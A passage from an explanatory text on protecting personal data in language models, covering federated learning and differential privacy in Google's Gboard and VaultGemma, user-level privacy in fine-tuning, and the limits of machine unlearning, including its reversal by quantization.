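Google uses these methods in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. With federated learning, each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on what its owner has typed and sends back only the change to the weights. Google combines the changes from thousands of phones and sends out the improved model. Google doesn't need to collect the text, so it avoids the risks of keeping a central log and of staff reading what people typed.

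Federated learning alone doesn't stop the shared model from memorising an unusual phrase from someone's phone, and an individual update can reveal some of the text behind it. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how Google added clipping and noise when training more than 20 models, and used secure aggregation for two of them so that the server could access only the sum of many phones' updates. Google announced in 2024 that more than 30 Gboard models had user-level guarantees, with epsilon ranging from 0.994 to 13.69. The lowest value gives strong protection, but the highest allows one person's data to change the probability of a training result by a factor of nearly 900,000.

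Gboard's models have only a few million weights, so a phone can train one overnight. It could not train a chatbot a hundred thousand times larger. Feedback is also easy to get for a keyboard, because the next word a person types is the right answer. It is harder to check on a phone whether a chatbot's medical explanation was correct.

For larger models, Google has applied differential privacy in its data centres. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained from scratch with an epsilon of 2. When researchers gave the model 50 tokens from its training data, they found no sign that it could reproduce the next 50. But it performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

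VaultGemma's guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person's data. If someone's medical history were spread over ten passages, the limit could grow to 20, which is practically no limit. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) protected everything each person had contributed, but with models of only a few hundred million weights. A developer could reduce the loss of quality by pretraining on public text without noise and using differential privacy only for users' conversations. That would protect the users but not anyone whose details were in the public text.

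### Removing a person from a trained model

If a developer trained without such limits and a user later wants their data removed, the only exact remedy is to retrain without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) reduces the computation this takes by dividing the data into separate pieces and training a model on each. The system combines the models' answers by vote, and a deletion requires retraining only one model. With 20 pieces, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But 100 deletions from random users would probably require retraining all 20 models. Each model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model.

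Approximate methods instead train the existing model to make the unwanted text less likely. It is hard to tell whether they have worked, because the model may refuse to give someone's address when asked directly but still reveal it in another language or in response to an indirect question. If the developer applies this training more strongly, the model can lose related knowledge that came from other people.

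Unlearned information can also come back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, that share rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid much of it.

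A developer also has to find a person's data before it can remove that data's influence, and privacy measures can make that harder. If one of the users whose images leaked asked OpenAI to remove their picture from its next model, the company might not know which picture was theirs.
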